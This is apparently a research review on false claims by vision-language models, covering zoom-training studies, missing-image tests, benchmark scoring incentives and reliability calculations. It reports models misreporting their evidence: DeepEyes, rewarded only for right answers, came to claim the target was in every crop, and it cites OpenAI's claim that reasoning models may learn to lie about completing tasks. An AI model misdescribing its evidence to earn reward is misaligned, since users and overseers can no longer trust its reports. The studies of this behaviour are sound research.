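| Model | Target in crop: reported | Target not in crop: reported | d′ (calculated) | c (calculated) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepEyes | 98.4% | 98.8% | −0.1 | −2.2 |
| PixelReasoner | 97.7% | 56.9% | 1.8 | −1.1 |
| CodeV | 12.1% | 0.7% | 1.3 | +1.8 |
| FaithTwI | 91.3% | 2.2% | 3.4 | +0.3 |

DeepEyes reported the target almost every time, whatever the crop showed, including for 98% of plain black images. CodeV, whose developers had rewarded it for zooming in on the right region, almost never made a false report, but only because it almost never reported the target at all. FaithTwI is Zhao and colleagues' own model.

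They also repeated the DeepEyes training and measured the model as it trained. Its accuracy without zooming on V*, which tests questions about small objects, rose from 71.9% to 83.3%. At the start of training, the model reported the target in 75.4% of crops that contained it and 51.7% of crops that didn't. By the end, it reported the target in every crop. Its d′ therefore fell from about 0.6 to zero, meaning it no longer distinguished crops with the target from crops without it.

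An attempt that zooms in and ends with the right answer earns the full reward even if the model misdescribes the crop. On 88.0% of V* questions, the trained DeepEyes model stated or implied an answer before it received the crop, and its final answer nearly always matched. When Zhao and colleagues removed the zoom, the model's V* accuracy rose from 81.8% to 83.8%.

A false report about a crop differs somewhat from a false claim about a photo. In V*, the target is somewhere in the full image, and the model may be describing what it recognized there. PixelReasoner reported the target in more than half of the crops that lacked it, yet it matched FaithTwI's score of 93.6 on RePOPE, the version of POPE with corrected labels.

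### Training that improves search without adding false claims

FaithTwI started from the same Qwen2.5-VL-7B as DeepEyes. Zhao and colleagues suspected that false reports arise when training questions don't require zooming, so they chose questions for which the right crop makes a difference. At each stage of training, they tested the current model on candidate questions with and without that crop, and kept a question only if

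$$\text{accuracy with the crop} - \text{accuracy without it} \ge \delta$$

where δ is a minimum gain. About 23% of the candidates passed. A further reward favored answering without the zoom when the model could do so reliably.

The researchers also trained the model on searches that fail. Before reinforcement learning, they trained it on 1,000 worked examples. Some showed a first zoom that missed the target and a second that found it, while others searched several regions and concluded that the question was unanswerable. Of the 13,000 questions used in reinforcement learning, 7.5% were unanswerable because the researchers had hidden the relevant part of the image. They made similar edits to parts of other images that weren't relevant to the question, so that the model couldn't treat signs of editing as a signal to refuse.

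Zhao and colleagues then trained versions without some of these parts. Each arrow in the table leads from the model without the training named in the first column to the model with it. Higher scores are better on HaloQuest, the benchmark with false-premise questions.

| Training added | V* accuracy | Measure of false claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepEyes training | 71.2% → 90.1% | POPE accuracy, three versions averaged: 86.5% → 87.8% |
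| DeepEyes training | 71.2% → 90.1% | POPE accuracy, adversarial: 85.9% → 84.0% |
| DeepEyes training, repeated by Zhao and colleagues | 71.9% → 83.3% (no zoom) | False reports about crops: 51.7% → 100% |
| FaithTwI: worked examples | 88.0% → 90.1% | False reports about crops: 96.3% → 2.2% |
| FaithTwI: unanswerable questions | 89.4% → 90.1% | HaloQuest: 31.7% → 70.7% |
| FaithTwI: question selection and extra reward | 90.1% → 90.1% | False reports about crops: 7.4% → 2.2% |

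The repeated DeepEyes training shows a clear trade-off between retrieval accuracy and avoiding false claims, and the adversarial POPE result shows a slight one. On the POPE average, both improved slightly. In the FaithTwI comparisons, false claims fell sharply while V* accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly. The largest rise was 2.1 points, or about four questions. A model that scores near 90% on V* can therefore make false reports at almost any rate, from 2% to 96%.

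Comparing finished models gives no sign of a general trade-off either. Across seven zooming models built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, V* accuracy has a calculated rank correlation of about +0.5 with the HaloQuest score and +0.3 with the RePOPE score. Some models are exceptions, such as Mini-o3, which had the second-highest V* accuracy (88.2%) but scored only 26.2% on HaloQuest.

FaithTwI's low false-report rate was measured on random replacement crops, which are usually easy to recognize as wrong. When its own crops missed the target, it made a false report in 18.2% of cases, though there were only 22 such crops.

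### Questions about an image that isn't there

A more extreme test removes the image and leaves the question. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5*, published in August 2025, describes such a test using CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts. It reports that OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o3 gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

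o3 was good at finding details but still made false claims. Its V* accuracy, 95.7%, was the highest in Zheng and colleagues' comparison. But OpenAI also reports that GPT-5 has better visual reasoning than o3 and uses 50 to 80% fewer output tokens, which is evidence against a trade-off between visual skill and avoiding false claims. Both models reason before answering, so reasoning alone can't account for o3's behavior. OpenAI suggests that a reasoning model may learn to be overconfident, or to lie about completing a task, because training rewards it.

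A larger study, *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), found that the problem persisted. The researchers wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories, such as X-rays, birds and license plates, and sent them without the images to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, each with supporting details.

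That average is far above OpenAI's 9%, but the tests differ in their questions, settings and probably their definition of a confident answer. Asadi and colleagues counted a response as confident if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty. Adding a common prompt instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models. The models' consumer apps mentioned the missing image more often than the versions for programmers did, until the researchers added a line stating that there was one attachment.

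Every trial in a missing-image test lacks an image, so a low rate of confident answers could come from detecting the absence or from a general tendency to decline. The test also doesn't measure object recognition, since a model could detect every missing image and still report an umbrella in a photo of an empty beach.

### Why visual benchmarks didn't predict this

Ordinary visual benchmarks include an image with every question, so they don't test whether a model notices when one is missing. Many of the questions can also be answered without the image. When Asadi and colleagues gave four models the questions from six visual benchmarks without the images, the models kept 70 to 80% of their usual accuracy on average.

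On MicroVQA, a multiple-choice test about microscope images, GPT-5.1 answered 61.5% of the questions correctly with the images and 43.8% without them, so it kept 71% of its accuracy. Some of that was luck, since random guessing among five options would score 20%. After subtracting 20 percentage points from both scores, the model kept 57%. The rest of its success without images must come from clues in the questions, general knowledge or earlier exposure to the benchmark.

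The text of a question can contain strong clues to the answer. Asadi and colleagues trained a small language model that can't process images on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, it outperformed every leading multimodal model they compared and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Asking a model to guess doesn't reveal all such clues. When GPT-5.1 was told that the image was missing and had to guess, its accuracy on three benchmarks was lower than when the prompt didn't mention that it was missing.

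Training, like the benchmarks, can let a model do well without using the image. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) argues that a model that ignores the image can do almost as well on the standard training objective as one that uses it. In a check on ten subject areas, for 46.1% of the questions, at least one of five commercial models answered correctly without the image. But the benefit of having the image ranged from 1.2 to 77.3 points across areas, so some benchmarks do depend heavily on vision.

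Asadi and colleagues tried to correct three benchmarks by removing every question that any of three models had answered correctly without its image. This removed about three quarters of the questions, and GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. The drop makes the model look less reliant on images than it is, because with five options, three models guessing independently at random would eliminate 49% of the questions. The procedure also keeps questions whose wording points to a wrong answer, which is probably why 15.4% is below the 20% expected from guessing. The researchers warn against reading the new scores as absolute measures, and they don't claim that models never use images.

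The same comparison can serve as a safeguard while a system is running. In a companion study of heart images, the researchers built a system that compares each model's answer with the one it gives without the image. The individual models still described images they had not received, but the combined system never did, and its diagnostic accuracy did not drop.

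## What could make better retrieval and more false claims go together

Better retrieval came with more false claims in the larger MMNeedle haystacks, and again when researchers repeated the training of DeepEyes, the model that learned to zoom in. In most of the other comparisons, the two were unrelated or better retrieval came with fewer false claims. To explain why better retrieval sometimes comes with more false claims, a cause must affect models that are good at finding things more than it affects other models. Several plausible causes of false claims don't meet this condition.

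### Scores that never reward "none"

A model may give a location simply because guessing pays. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, make this argument about language models in general and compare them to students who guess in an exam. Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, the expected scores are

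$$E[\text{answer}] = p \cdot 1 + (1-p) \cdot 0 = p, \qquad E[\text{abstain}] = 0$$

When a benchmark scores "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, even an answer with a 1% chance of being right is worth giving. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade this way. A model that always guesses scores higher on them than an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure, so developers who optimize for these scores encourage guessing.

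A penalty for mistakes changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, answering beats abstaining only when

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > t$$

A mistake loses 1 point when the confidence threshold t is 0.5 and 9 points when t is 0.9. A model that is 60% confident should therefore answer at t = 0.5, where it would gain 0.2 points on average, and abstain at t = 0.9, where answering would lose 3 points on average. Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to include t in the prompt because a model can't otherwise apply the right threshold.

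"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes false claims to both training and grading. It proves that a model fitted to error-free text will still make errors on facts with no pattern to learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, for example, the model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. According to the paper, such errors survive later training because of how models are graded. It adds that search tools don't remove the incentive to guess, because grading still rewards guessing whenever the search fails.

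For images, this argument applies directly to tests where the target is always present, since "none" is then always wrong. MMNeedle is different because "-1" is the right answer in half of the trials. Suppose a model puts the probability that the photo is present at π, and the location it would give has probability q of being right if the photo is there. A location then earns πq on average and "-1" earns 1 − π, so giving a location is better when

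$$\pi > \frac{1}{1+q}$$

Right-or-wrong scoring could by itself produce the association between better retrieval and more false claims. Under this scoring, the better a model is at locating photos, the less sure it has to be that the target is present for giving a location to be a better bet than saying it is absent. With 40 photos, when the target was present and the model gave a location, GPT-4o was right 82% of the time and Claude 3 Opus 7% of the time. Giving a location is therefore the better bet for GPT-4o when the probability that the target is present is above 0.55, and for Claude 3 Opus when it is above 0.94 (all figures calculated).

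The MMNeedle results don't fit this prediction well. Claude should have answered "-1" in nearly every trial, but it claimed to have found 46% of the absent photos. GPT-4o's cut-off rises to 0.79 with 160 photos, yet the model almost stopped using "-1". If incentives shaped these models, they created a general habit of answering rather than a sensible response to this test.

RexSeek provides the clearest support. It rejected no requests to find absent people when its training data contained no such requests, and 54% when the data included them. Geigle and colleagues' models are a counterexample, because they were probably less likely to answer yes after being trained to locate objects from descriptions that always had a match. It is also unclear why the incentive would affect some models more than others, since most developers use similar benchmarks.

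Another objection is that models may not respond to penalties at all. The evidence here comes from three text-only studies. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) told models the penalty for a wrong answer and asked them to use their confidence to decide whether to abstain, but this barely changed how often they abstained. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found Gemma 27B more responsive. Without instructions, the model tended to abstain when its confidence fell below about 39%. When given a threshold, it partly followed it, but gave its own confidence only about two thirds of the weight it should have. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), an instruction alone stopped GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from answering without evidence.

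These results concern whether a stated penalty can change how a finished model behaves, so they don't show whether years of right-or-wrong scores created the habit. To test that, researchers could train copies of one multimodal model on the same photos with different penalties for false locations. If incentives are the cause, the false-alarm rate should fall as the penalty rises, while sensitivity stays about the same. For text models, *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) recommends a cheaper version that keeps the task fixed and varies only the wording about incentives.

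### Things that nearly fit

A model that detects more detail may also find more things that almost match. If the target is a man in a red hat but the image shows only a man in a blue hat, a weak model may recognize nothing and answer "none", while a stronger one may find the man in the blue hat and point to him. If near-matches explain the association, false claims should become more common as the absent target becomes more similar to something in the image, and this effect should be strongest in the models that retrieve most accurately.

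The most direct evidence on the first prediction comes from *FINER* (Xiao, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which asked InternVL3.5-14B yes/no questions at seven levels of detail. At the lowest level, a question named a single object that wasn't in the image. Higher levels added attributes and relations, but only one element of each description was false. On one set of images, the model correctly answered "no" about 80% of the time at the lowest level and about 20% at the three highest levels. On another set, the figure fell from about 58% to about 15%.

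A model that checked each element separately shouldn't show this pattern. Adding true details still leaves it one false element to catch, and any mistake about the true ones would only make it answer "no" more often. The model seems instead to judge how well the whole description fits the image, so that five correct details outweigh a wrong one. However, the more detailed questions were also longer, and some of their false elements were relations, which are harder to check than objects. Every correct answer was "no", so a tendency to agree with long descriptions would produce the same results.

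The main FINER benchmark corrects for part of this. It pairs each false description with a true one and offers five answer choices for each, such as "No, but I can see cat and door frame". A model gets credit only if it answers both correctly, so guessing scores 4%. On questions about relations, InternVL3.5 scored 49.8% with 8 billion parameters, 47.0% with 14 billion and 66.8% with 38 billion. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 77.8%. More capable models therefore tended to be better at telling a near-match from a match, but the near-match explanation would require them to be worse at it.

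Questions were harder when they were worded as if a false detail were true. InternVL3.5-14B scored 74.5% when asked whether it could see the objects in a list, but 21.8% on questions like "what is on the blue rock?" when the rock might not be blue.

Xiao and colleagues also trained four models on pairs of right and wrong answers to such questions, about both true and false descriptions. V* measures how well a model finds small details:

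| Model | Relations, both questions right | V* accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 7.6% → 24.2% | 53.9% → 55.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.1% → 38.3% | 72.7% → 72.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 49.8% → 64.1% | 69.1% → 71.2% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 47.0% → 71.2% | 68.0% → 70.2% |

The gains on V* amount to four questions at most, so they may be due to chance, but learning to reject near-matches didn't harm visual search. Training SAM 3 on hard negatives similarly improved its judgement of whether an object is present without changing its location score.

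Near-matches can't explain all false claims. DeepEyes reported its target in 98% of completely black crops, which contain nothing like it. Near-matches also don't explain why Claude made fewer false claims with 640 photos than with 160, since the larger set had more photos to confuse with the target.

A better experiment would vary only similarity. *GeoContext* (2026), a test of whether models wrongly confirm where a photo was taken, reports a separate false-alarm rate, and therefore a separate d′, for each distance between the claimed and true locations.

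*Human-Like Attention?* (2026) has a suitable design for testing this with objects. The target is a yellow square among as many as 255 other shapes, and half of the images don't contain it. In one condition, the other shapes are yellow circles and blue circles, so none of them is square. In another, they are yellow circles and blue squares, so each shares either its color or its shape with the target. A further condition adds texture, and every other shape shares two of the target's three features. The number of shapes stays the same across conditions, so the effect of similarity can be measured separately from the effect of the number of candidates. Running this test on models with different retrieval scores would show whether near-matches mislead the better ones more.

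### Objects that usually occur together

A multimodal model may report a keyboard in a photo of a desk with a mouse without detecting one, because its language model was trained on many descriptions that mention a mouse and a keyboard together. This could explain why better retrieval goes with more false claims only if the models that are best at retrieval also have the strongest learned associations between objects, perhaps because their language models are larger.

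*Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that high-capacity models sometimes infer too much from a scene and report objects that would fit there but are absent. The evidence is 18 chosen examples, though, and in one of them Gemini 3 Pro made the opposite error, missing something that was present.

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, looked inside five models for the source of these errors. They used POPE's adversarial questions, whose absent objects often appear alongside the objects in the picture. Their method, activation patching, starts with an ordinary run of the model. The researchers then repeat the run with enough random noise in the image data to reduce accuracy to chance. Finally, they run the noisy version again but restore one component, such as the attention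 part of one layer, to its state in the ordinary run. The effect of component C is

$$\mathrm{IE}(C) = \Delta_{\text{restored}} - \Delta_{\text{noisy}}$$

where Δ is the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the wrong one.

Liu and colleagues did this for 1,000 questions per model and compared correct rejections with false claims. Between 26 and 48 components in each model behaved differently in the two cases. They call the components with a larger effect on correct answers the grounding pathway, and those with a larger effect on false claims the hallucination pathway. The grounding components were mostly in the middle and later layers, while the hallucination components were mostly in the early layers and at the two ends of the network.

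When a model made a false claim, restoring a grounding component usually pushed it further towards the wrong answer. Liu and colleagues conclude that the visual evidence is present in these cases, but that the components that should carry it carry the expected answer instead. The result may be less informative than that, because restoring a component brings back part of the ordinary run and so tends to push the model towards whatever it answered there. If that answer was wrong, any component that contributes much to the decision will push towards the wrong answer.

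The researchers then weakened the hallucination components by multiplying their outputs by 0.25 or 0.5. This cut false claims by 40% to 76%, while accuracy fell by at most 2 points. Accuracy combines hits and correct rejections, however, so the published figures also imply a hit rate, if half of the questions concerned present objects as in POPE:

| Model | False-alarm rate | Hit rate (calculated) | d′ (calculated) | c (calculated) |
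| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.4% → 4.0% | 85% → 78% | 2.4 → 2.5 | +0.2 → +0.5 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 5.0% → 3.0% | 82% → 80% | 2.6 → 2.7 | +0.4 → +0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 18.4% → 4.4% | 88% → 74% | 2.1 → 2.3 | −0.1 → +0.5 |
| InternVL3-8B | 15.6% → 5.6% | 92% → 78% | 2.4 → 2.4 | −0.2 → +0.4 |
| InternVL3-14B | 15.5% → 9.0% | 92% → 85% | 2.4 → 2.4 | −0.2 → +0.2 |

The 76% reduction was in Llama-3.2, which made 14 fewer false claims per 100 absent objects but also missed 14 more of every 100 present ones. In all five models, the criterion moved towards "no" and sensitivity changed by less than chance could explain. (Liu and colleagues say they tested on 400 questions, but Llama's accuracy of 84.6% is impossible with 400 and fits 500. Some figures may therefore include the 100 questions they used to choose the settings.)

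The reduction also extended beyond expected objects. In Llama-3.2, the same change cut false claims by 76% for adversarial objects, 74% for popular ones and 80% for random ones. If the weakened components carried expectations about which objects occur together, the effect should have been largest for adversarial objects, so a general shift in the threshold fits better.

At a fixed sensitivity, making fewer false claims always means getting fewer hits, and weakening these components didn't avoid that loss. But better retrieval would unavoidably bring more false claims only if greater sensitivity also lowered the threshold. In these five models, the threshold moved while sensitivity stayed about the same. Switching off the grounding components, by contrast, reduced accuracy to chance in every model. Sensitivity and the tendency to say yes therefore seem to depend on partly different components,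 and these results give no reason to think that a model that sees better must say yes more readily.

Expectations still matter for many false claims, since models report adversarial objects much more often than random ones. But expectations can't explain the false claims on MMNeedle, because its haystacks are random collections of photos, where a photo of a pizza gives no reason to expect one of an airliner.

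Objects expected in a scene often also resemble something in the picture, but an experiment could separate the effects of expectation and resemblance. Suppose a beach photo contains a blue umbrella but no red umbrella, beach ball or microscope. A red umbrella would be expected and similar to the blue one, a beach ball would be expected but unlike anything in the photo, and a microscope would be neither expected nor similar. More false claims about the beach ball than the microscope would suggest that expectations contribute to the errors, while more false claims about the red umbrella than the beach ball would suggest that resemblance does.

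### Training that makes a model say yes more readily

Post-training, the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, might make a model more likely to give an answer without changing how well it perceives images. If so, a model's hits and false alarms should both rise during post-training while d′ stays constant. Better retrieval would then be associated with more false claims if the developers who invest most in retrieval also train their models to answer most often.

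Chodavarapu (2026), in *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, reports a small example in LLaVA-1.5-7B. He trained it on 1,996 multiple-choice questions about position, color, number and parts, with wrong options that differed only slightly from the right one. All the questions were about objects that were present. Accuracy on a separate test of spatial relations rose from 57.6% to 60.8%, and the model became more inclined to answer yes on POPE.

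Attending to finer detail can't be the whole reason the model made more false claims. Chodavarapu had first used a faulty version of the training, in which 97% of the scored positions were placeholders for the image rather than parts of the answer. That version made the model worse on independent tests, yet it also made the model more likely to answer yes. The training questions never involved an absent object, which may have contributed, as the incentive explanation predicts.

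Xiao and colleagues saw a different problem when they trained InternVL3.5-8B to imitate correct answers only for false descriptions. Its accuracy on RePOPE, the corrected version of POPE, fell from 91.5% to 69.1%. When the training also included true descriptions, accuracy was 92.2%. The model had probably learned to say no too often, though accuracy alone can't confirm this. Lee's results are clearer, because shifting the original model's threshold reproduced almost all of the change in POPE accuracy after preference training.

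Post-training can also change sensitivity, at least in text-only models. *Represented but misread* tested six language models, before and after post-training, on whether they could tell if a German text was written by a human or an AI. Post-training lowered d′ by 0.34 on average, although simple classifiers could still separate the texts using the models' internal states. For true and false statements containing a negation, post-training instead improved sensitivity, correcting answers that several of the original models had got wrong. When told how common each kind of text was, the original models adjusted their answers too little, and most of the post-trained ones adjusted them too much. A multimodal model that adjusts too much might treat a request for a location as strong evidence that the target is there, but nobody seems to have tested this.

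The repeated DeepEyes training also conflicts with a pure change in threshold, because the model's d′ fell to zero as its false reports increased.

To test this explanation properly, researchers would need to run the same trials, with the object present or absent, on one multimodal model after each stage of its training. They could also measure the result as Dong and colleagues do with a text model, by varying the amount of evidence for "yes" rather than using two fixed kinds of trial, and plotting how often the model gives that answer. The steepness of the curve corresponds to sensitivity, and the point where it crosses from mostly "no" to mostly "yes" corresponds to the criterion. With images, researchers could fade an object in gradually. Post-training that affects only the criterion would shift the curve sideways without changing its steepness.

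### No causal link

The association might also come from the choice of models and tests. In MMNeedle, it depends heavily on OpenAI's two models, which may share an answering style. Adding a second caption to the test also reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude when the target photos were absent.

In results from Xiao and colleagues, the relation between visual search and false claims depends heavily on which test measures the false claims. Across the five models they examined before FINER training or another correction, search accuracy on V* has a rank correlation of +0.9 with the score on HaloQuest, which includes questions with a false premise, but −0.1 with accuracy on DASH, a yes/no test built from deliberately difficult photos (both calculated). The HaloQuest result suggests that better search goes with fewer false claims, while the DASH result suggests no relation.

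For 200 images, Chodavarapu compared how accurately a model answered his detailed questions about each image with how often LLaVA-1.5 gave wrong answers about which objects were in it. The correlation was about −0.05, with a 95% interval from −0.19 to 0.09. This rules out a moderate link, but it is weak evidence about retrieval because each image had at most six presence questions, and models could answer many of his questions about parts without seeing the picture.

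DeepEyes got better at retrieval and made more false reports during the same training, so differences between models don't explain the result. Even so, better retrieval may not have caused the false reports. Training rewarded right answers regardless of what the model said about its crops, which could have produced both changes. FaithTwI later matched DeepEyes's V* accuracy with false reports in only 2% of crops that lacked the target.

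Changing photo resolution would help test whether better retrieval itself causes false claims. Sharper photos should make targets easier to find without changing a model's training, priors or tendency to answer. If the false-alarm rate rose with the hit rate, that would support a causal link, most likely through near-matches. If the false-alarm rate fell or stayed the same, the association would have to come from differences between the models.

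The table compares the four proposed causes with the main cases. A dash means that the case doesn't help decide. The incentive fits the most cases, and it is the only cause that clearly fits the repeated DeepEyes training.

| Case | Incentive | Near-matches | Expected objects | Post-training moves only the criterion | No causal link |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMNeedle, 40 to 160 photos | – | partly | conflicts | – | fits |
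| Location training (Geigle and colleagues) | conflicts | conflicts | fits | fits | fits |
| Absent people (HumanRef, RexSeek) | fits | – | – | – | fits |
| Impossible screen instructions | fits | – | – | fits | fits |
| SAM 3 with hard negatives | fits | partly | – | – | fits |
| Repeated DeepEyes training | fits | conflicts | – | conflicts | conflicts |
| Detailed false descriptions (Xiao and colleagues) | – | partly | – | – | fits |
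| Weakened components (Liu and colleagues) | – | – | partly | fits | – |
| Detailed questions about present objects (Chodavarapu) | fits | – | – | – | fits |

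## Whether a retrieval or grounding score is evidence of reliability

Someone who searches with a model needs to know how likely a location is to be right when the model gives one. Reliability here means that probability. It depends on both the model and how often the thing people ask for is present.

Let r be the share of requests whose target is present, A the exact accuracy, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate. Then

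$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{location given}) = \frac{rA}{rH + (1-r)F}$$

The numerator is the share of requests that get the right location, and the denominator is the share that get any location. If every request in a test has a target, r is 1 and F drops out of the formula, so the test can't measure F however many trials it has.

### The same model with rarer targets

*Multimodal Needle in a Haystack* reports A, H and F for each model, which is enough to calculate how reliable the model's locations would be at any target frequency. The last three columns show the share of each model's locations that would be correct with 40 photos.

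| Model | Exact accuracy | Target always present (calculated) | Present half the time (calculated) | Present one time in ten (calculated) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 81.8% | 82% | 50% | 12% |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 45.2% | 46% | 31% | 9% |
| GPT-4V | 34.2% | 35% | 21% | 5% |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | 4.8% | 6% | 4% | 1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4.6% | 7% | 4% | 1% |

If 100 of 1,000 searches had a target, GPT-4o would give a location in nearly all of those 100 and in 587 of the other 900. Of its roughly 686 locations, 82 would be right. Claude would give about 480 locations, and five would be right.

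A location from GPT-4o is therefore about 12 times as likely to be right as one from Claude, but it is still wrong seven times out of eight. A user could not infer this from an exact accuracy of 81.8%. For half of GPT-4o's locations to be right at this frequency, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 65% to 7% while its hit rate stayed the same.

The calculation assumes that H and F stay the same as targets become rarer. This is reasonable for a model that processes each request separately, since it can't learn how common targets are. The calculation also assumes that the test's labels are correct. Any matches missing from the labels would raise the figures slightly.

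### What a high score does tell a user

The best argument for relying on retrieval scores is that a model can't judge whether an object is absent if it wouldn't recognize that object. If it can't tell a red umbrella from a red towel, its answer that there is no umbrella carries little information, even when it happens to be true.

The MMNeedle results support this. With 40 photos and the target present half the time, GPT-4o's "-1" answers would be right 99% of the time, Gemini Pro 1.5's 98%, GPT-4V's 96%, Gemini Pro 1.0's 79% and Claude's 62% (all calculated). The models rank in the same order by exact accuracy. GPT-4o rarely answered "-1", but when it did, the photo was almost always missing. Sensitivity (d′) also tended to be higher in models with higher exact accuracy, although Gemini Pro 1.5's was slightly above GPT-4o's.

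The reliability of the models' locations follows the same order when the target is present one time in ten. This is partly because exact accuracy is in the numerator of the formula. A large enough difference in false-alarm rates could still have reversed the order, but the highest rate was only twice the lowest, while the best model's exact accuracy was 18 times the worst model's.

A gap in retrieval can be large enough to settle a comparison without any absent-target trials. For example, GPT-4o and Claude can be compared using only their exact accuracies and hit rates. If targets were present one time in ten, at least 8% of the locations GPT-4o gave would be right, even if it gave one for every absent photo. At most 7% of Claude's locations would be right, even if it never gave a location for an absent photo (both figures are calculated). A user choosing between them for finding photos could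 therefore safely choose GPT-4o.

### What the score leaves out

The same bounds show that the score is weak evidence of a model's level of reliability. When one request in ten has a target, GPT-4o's exact accuracy and hit rate are compatible with anywhere from 8% to 82% of the locations it gives being right, depending on its false-alarm rate.

When two models have similar retrieval scores, which one is better can also depend on their false-alarm rates. With ten photos, GPT-4o found 97.0% of the targets and Gemini Pro 1.5 found 89.9%, but their false-alarm rates were 10.6% and 7.8%. If half of requests had a target, the locations GPT-4o gave would be right 89% of the time and Gemini's 86%. If one in ten did, Gemini's would be right 54% of the time and GPT-4o's 50% (all four figures are calculated). The order changes when about 28% of requests have a target. The 4-point gap at one in ten has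 a standard error of about 3 points, so it could be chance. Even so, the retrieval scores alone, which favor GPT-4o by 7 points, don't show that the two models might be this close.

A model's threshold for answering can also change while its score stays the same. When Huang, Ju and colleagues told GPT-5 to check whether a screen instruction was feasible, it began to reject nearly half of the impossible ones, and its accuracy on feasible ones didn't change. If half the instructions were impossible and the model acted on every instruction it didn't reject, the share of its actions that were correct would rise from 38% to 50% (calculated). A grounding test with only feasible instructions would have shown no change.

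Better grounding scores don't guarantee fewer false claims, since Geigle and colleagues found that training models to locate objects had little consistent effect on invented objects. SAM 3's benchmark includes absent targets in its combined score, but users can't tell from that single number whether to expect missed objects or invented ones.

### Yes/no questions and free descriptions

A developer could publish a POPE or CHAIR result beside the retrieval score. That would add information about false claims, but mostly for the kind of request the test uses.

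*THRONE* (Kaul, Li and colleagues, 2024) examined whether results from yes/no questions carry over to free descriptions. Models described each image in detail. Several language models then read the description, without the image, and judged whether it implied that each kind of object on a list was present. Each language model answered several wordings of the question, and a judgement counted only if all the answers agreed. This method avoids one of CHAIR's errors, matching words without regard to meaning. For example, if a description says that a fruit display would appeal to customers, CHAIR counts a person, although the sentence doesn't claim that anyone is in the picture. Kaul and colleagues report that their method made half as many wrong judgements as CHAIR when they compared both with human judgements.

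They found that a model with fewer false claims in answers to yes/no questions did not reliably make fewer in its descriptions, and that the two kinds of error were "often anti-correlated". In their examples, individual models made a false claim in one format but not the other. LLaVA-1.5 described a man hanging clothes on the back of a car without mentioning a traffic light, then answered yes when asked if there was one. In another case, a model correctly denied that a picture of bananas contained apples or oranges, but included both when describing it.

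These models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the strength of the relation may have changed. Writing style could also account for part of the relation. A model that writes short descriptions has few chances to invent objects but may still tend to answer yes to questions. Lee found a related mismatch in RLAIF-V, which invented fewer objects in captions than the original LLaVA-1.5 but had lower POPE accuracy.

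Kaul and colleagues also object that POPE asks about only three absent objects per picture, when most of the 80 kinds are absent. The false-alarm rate per question could still be accurate, but it is a poor guide to how many false claims a picture could produce. If a model wrongly says yes to 2% of questions about absent objects, independently of one another, it will make at least one false claim for 6% of pictures with three questions each and for 78% with 75 questions each (both calculated). A system that tags photos by checking every object on a list is closer to the 75-question case.

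### Where POPE's labels are weakest

The labelling errors that Neuhaus and Hein found in POPE affect its three versions unequally. Labels for absent objects are least certain in the adversarial version, where the objects are those a model is most likely to report by mistake. *SpecLook* (2026), a paper on improving the speed and reliability of models that zoom in, reports that the correction left 2,774 of 3,000 questions in the version with random absent objects, 2,727 in the popular version and 2,684 in the adversarial one. All three versions share the same questions about present objects, so the differences come from the absent ones. Combined with the share of ambiguous "yes" labels, these counts imply that about 1% of the random absent objects were too ambiguous to keep, compared with 7% of the adversarial ones (calculated).

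This matters more as models improve, because labelling errors make up a growing share of their apparent mistakes. *SpecLook* counted 234 answers that its system gave after a single view of the image and that were wrong under POPE's original labels. Under the corrected labels, 137 of these were right and 41 were excluded as ambiguous, leaving 56 (24%) as errors.

Incorrect benchmark labels can also make a reliability score look less useful than it is. The system gives each answer such a score, and a standard measure of the score's quality is how often a right answer scores higher than a wrong one. With DeepEyes as the zooming model, this measure rose from 80.5% to 89.6% when the researchers used the corrected labels.

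### Whether vision benchmarks test vision

*Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, May 2026) examined a different weakness. A model can answer many benchmark questions correctly with little of the visual evidence. The paper tested seven open models, including LLaVA-1.5 and three sizes of Qwen3-VL.

Lan and colleagues first deleted a random 75% of the pieces of image data that the language model receives. For two of the models, Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, POPE accuracy fell by only about 3%. The researchers acknowledge that the image encoder has already mixed information from different regions by that point, so the small drop doesn't mean that the models ignored three quarters of the picture.

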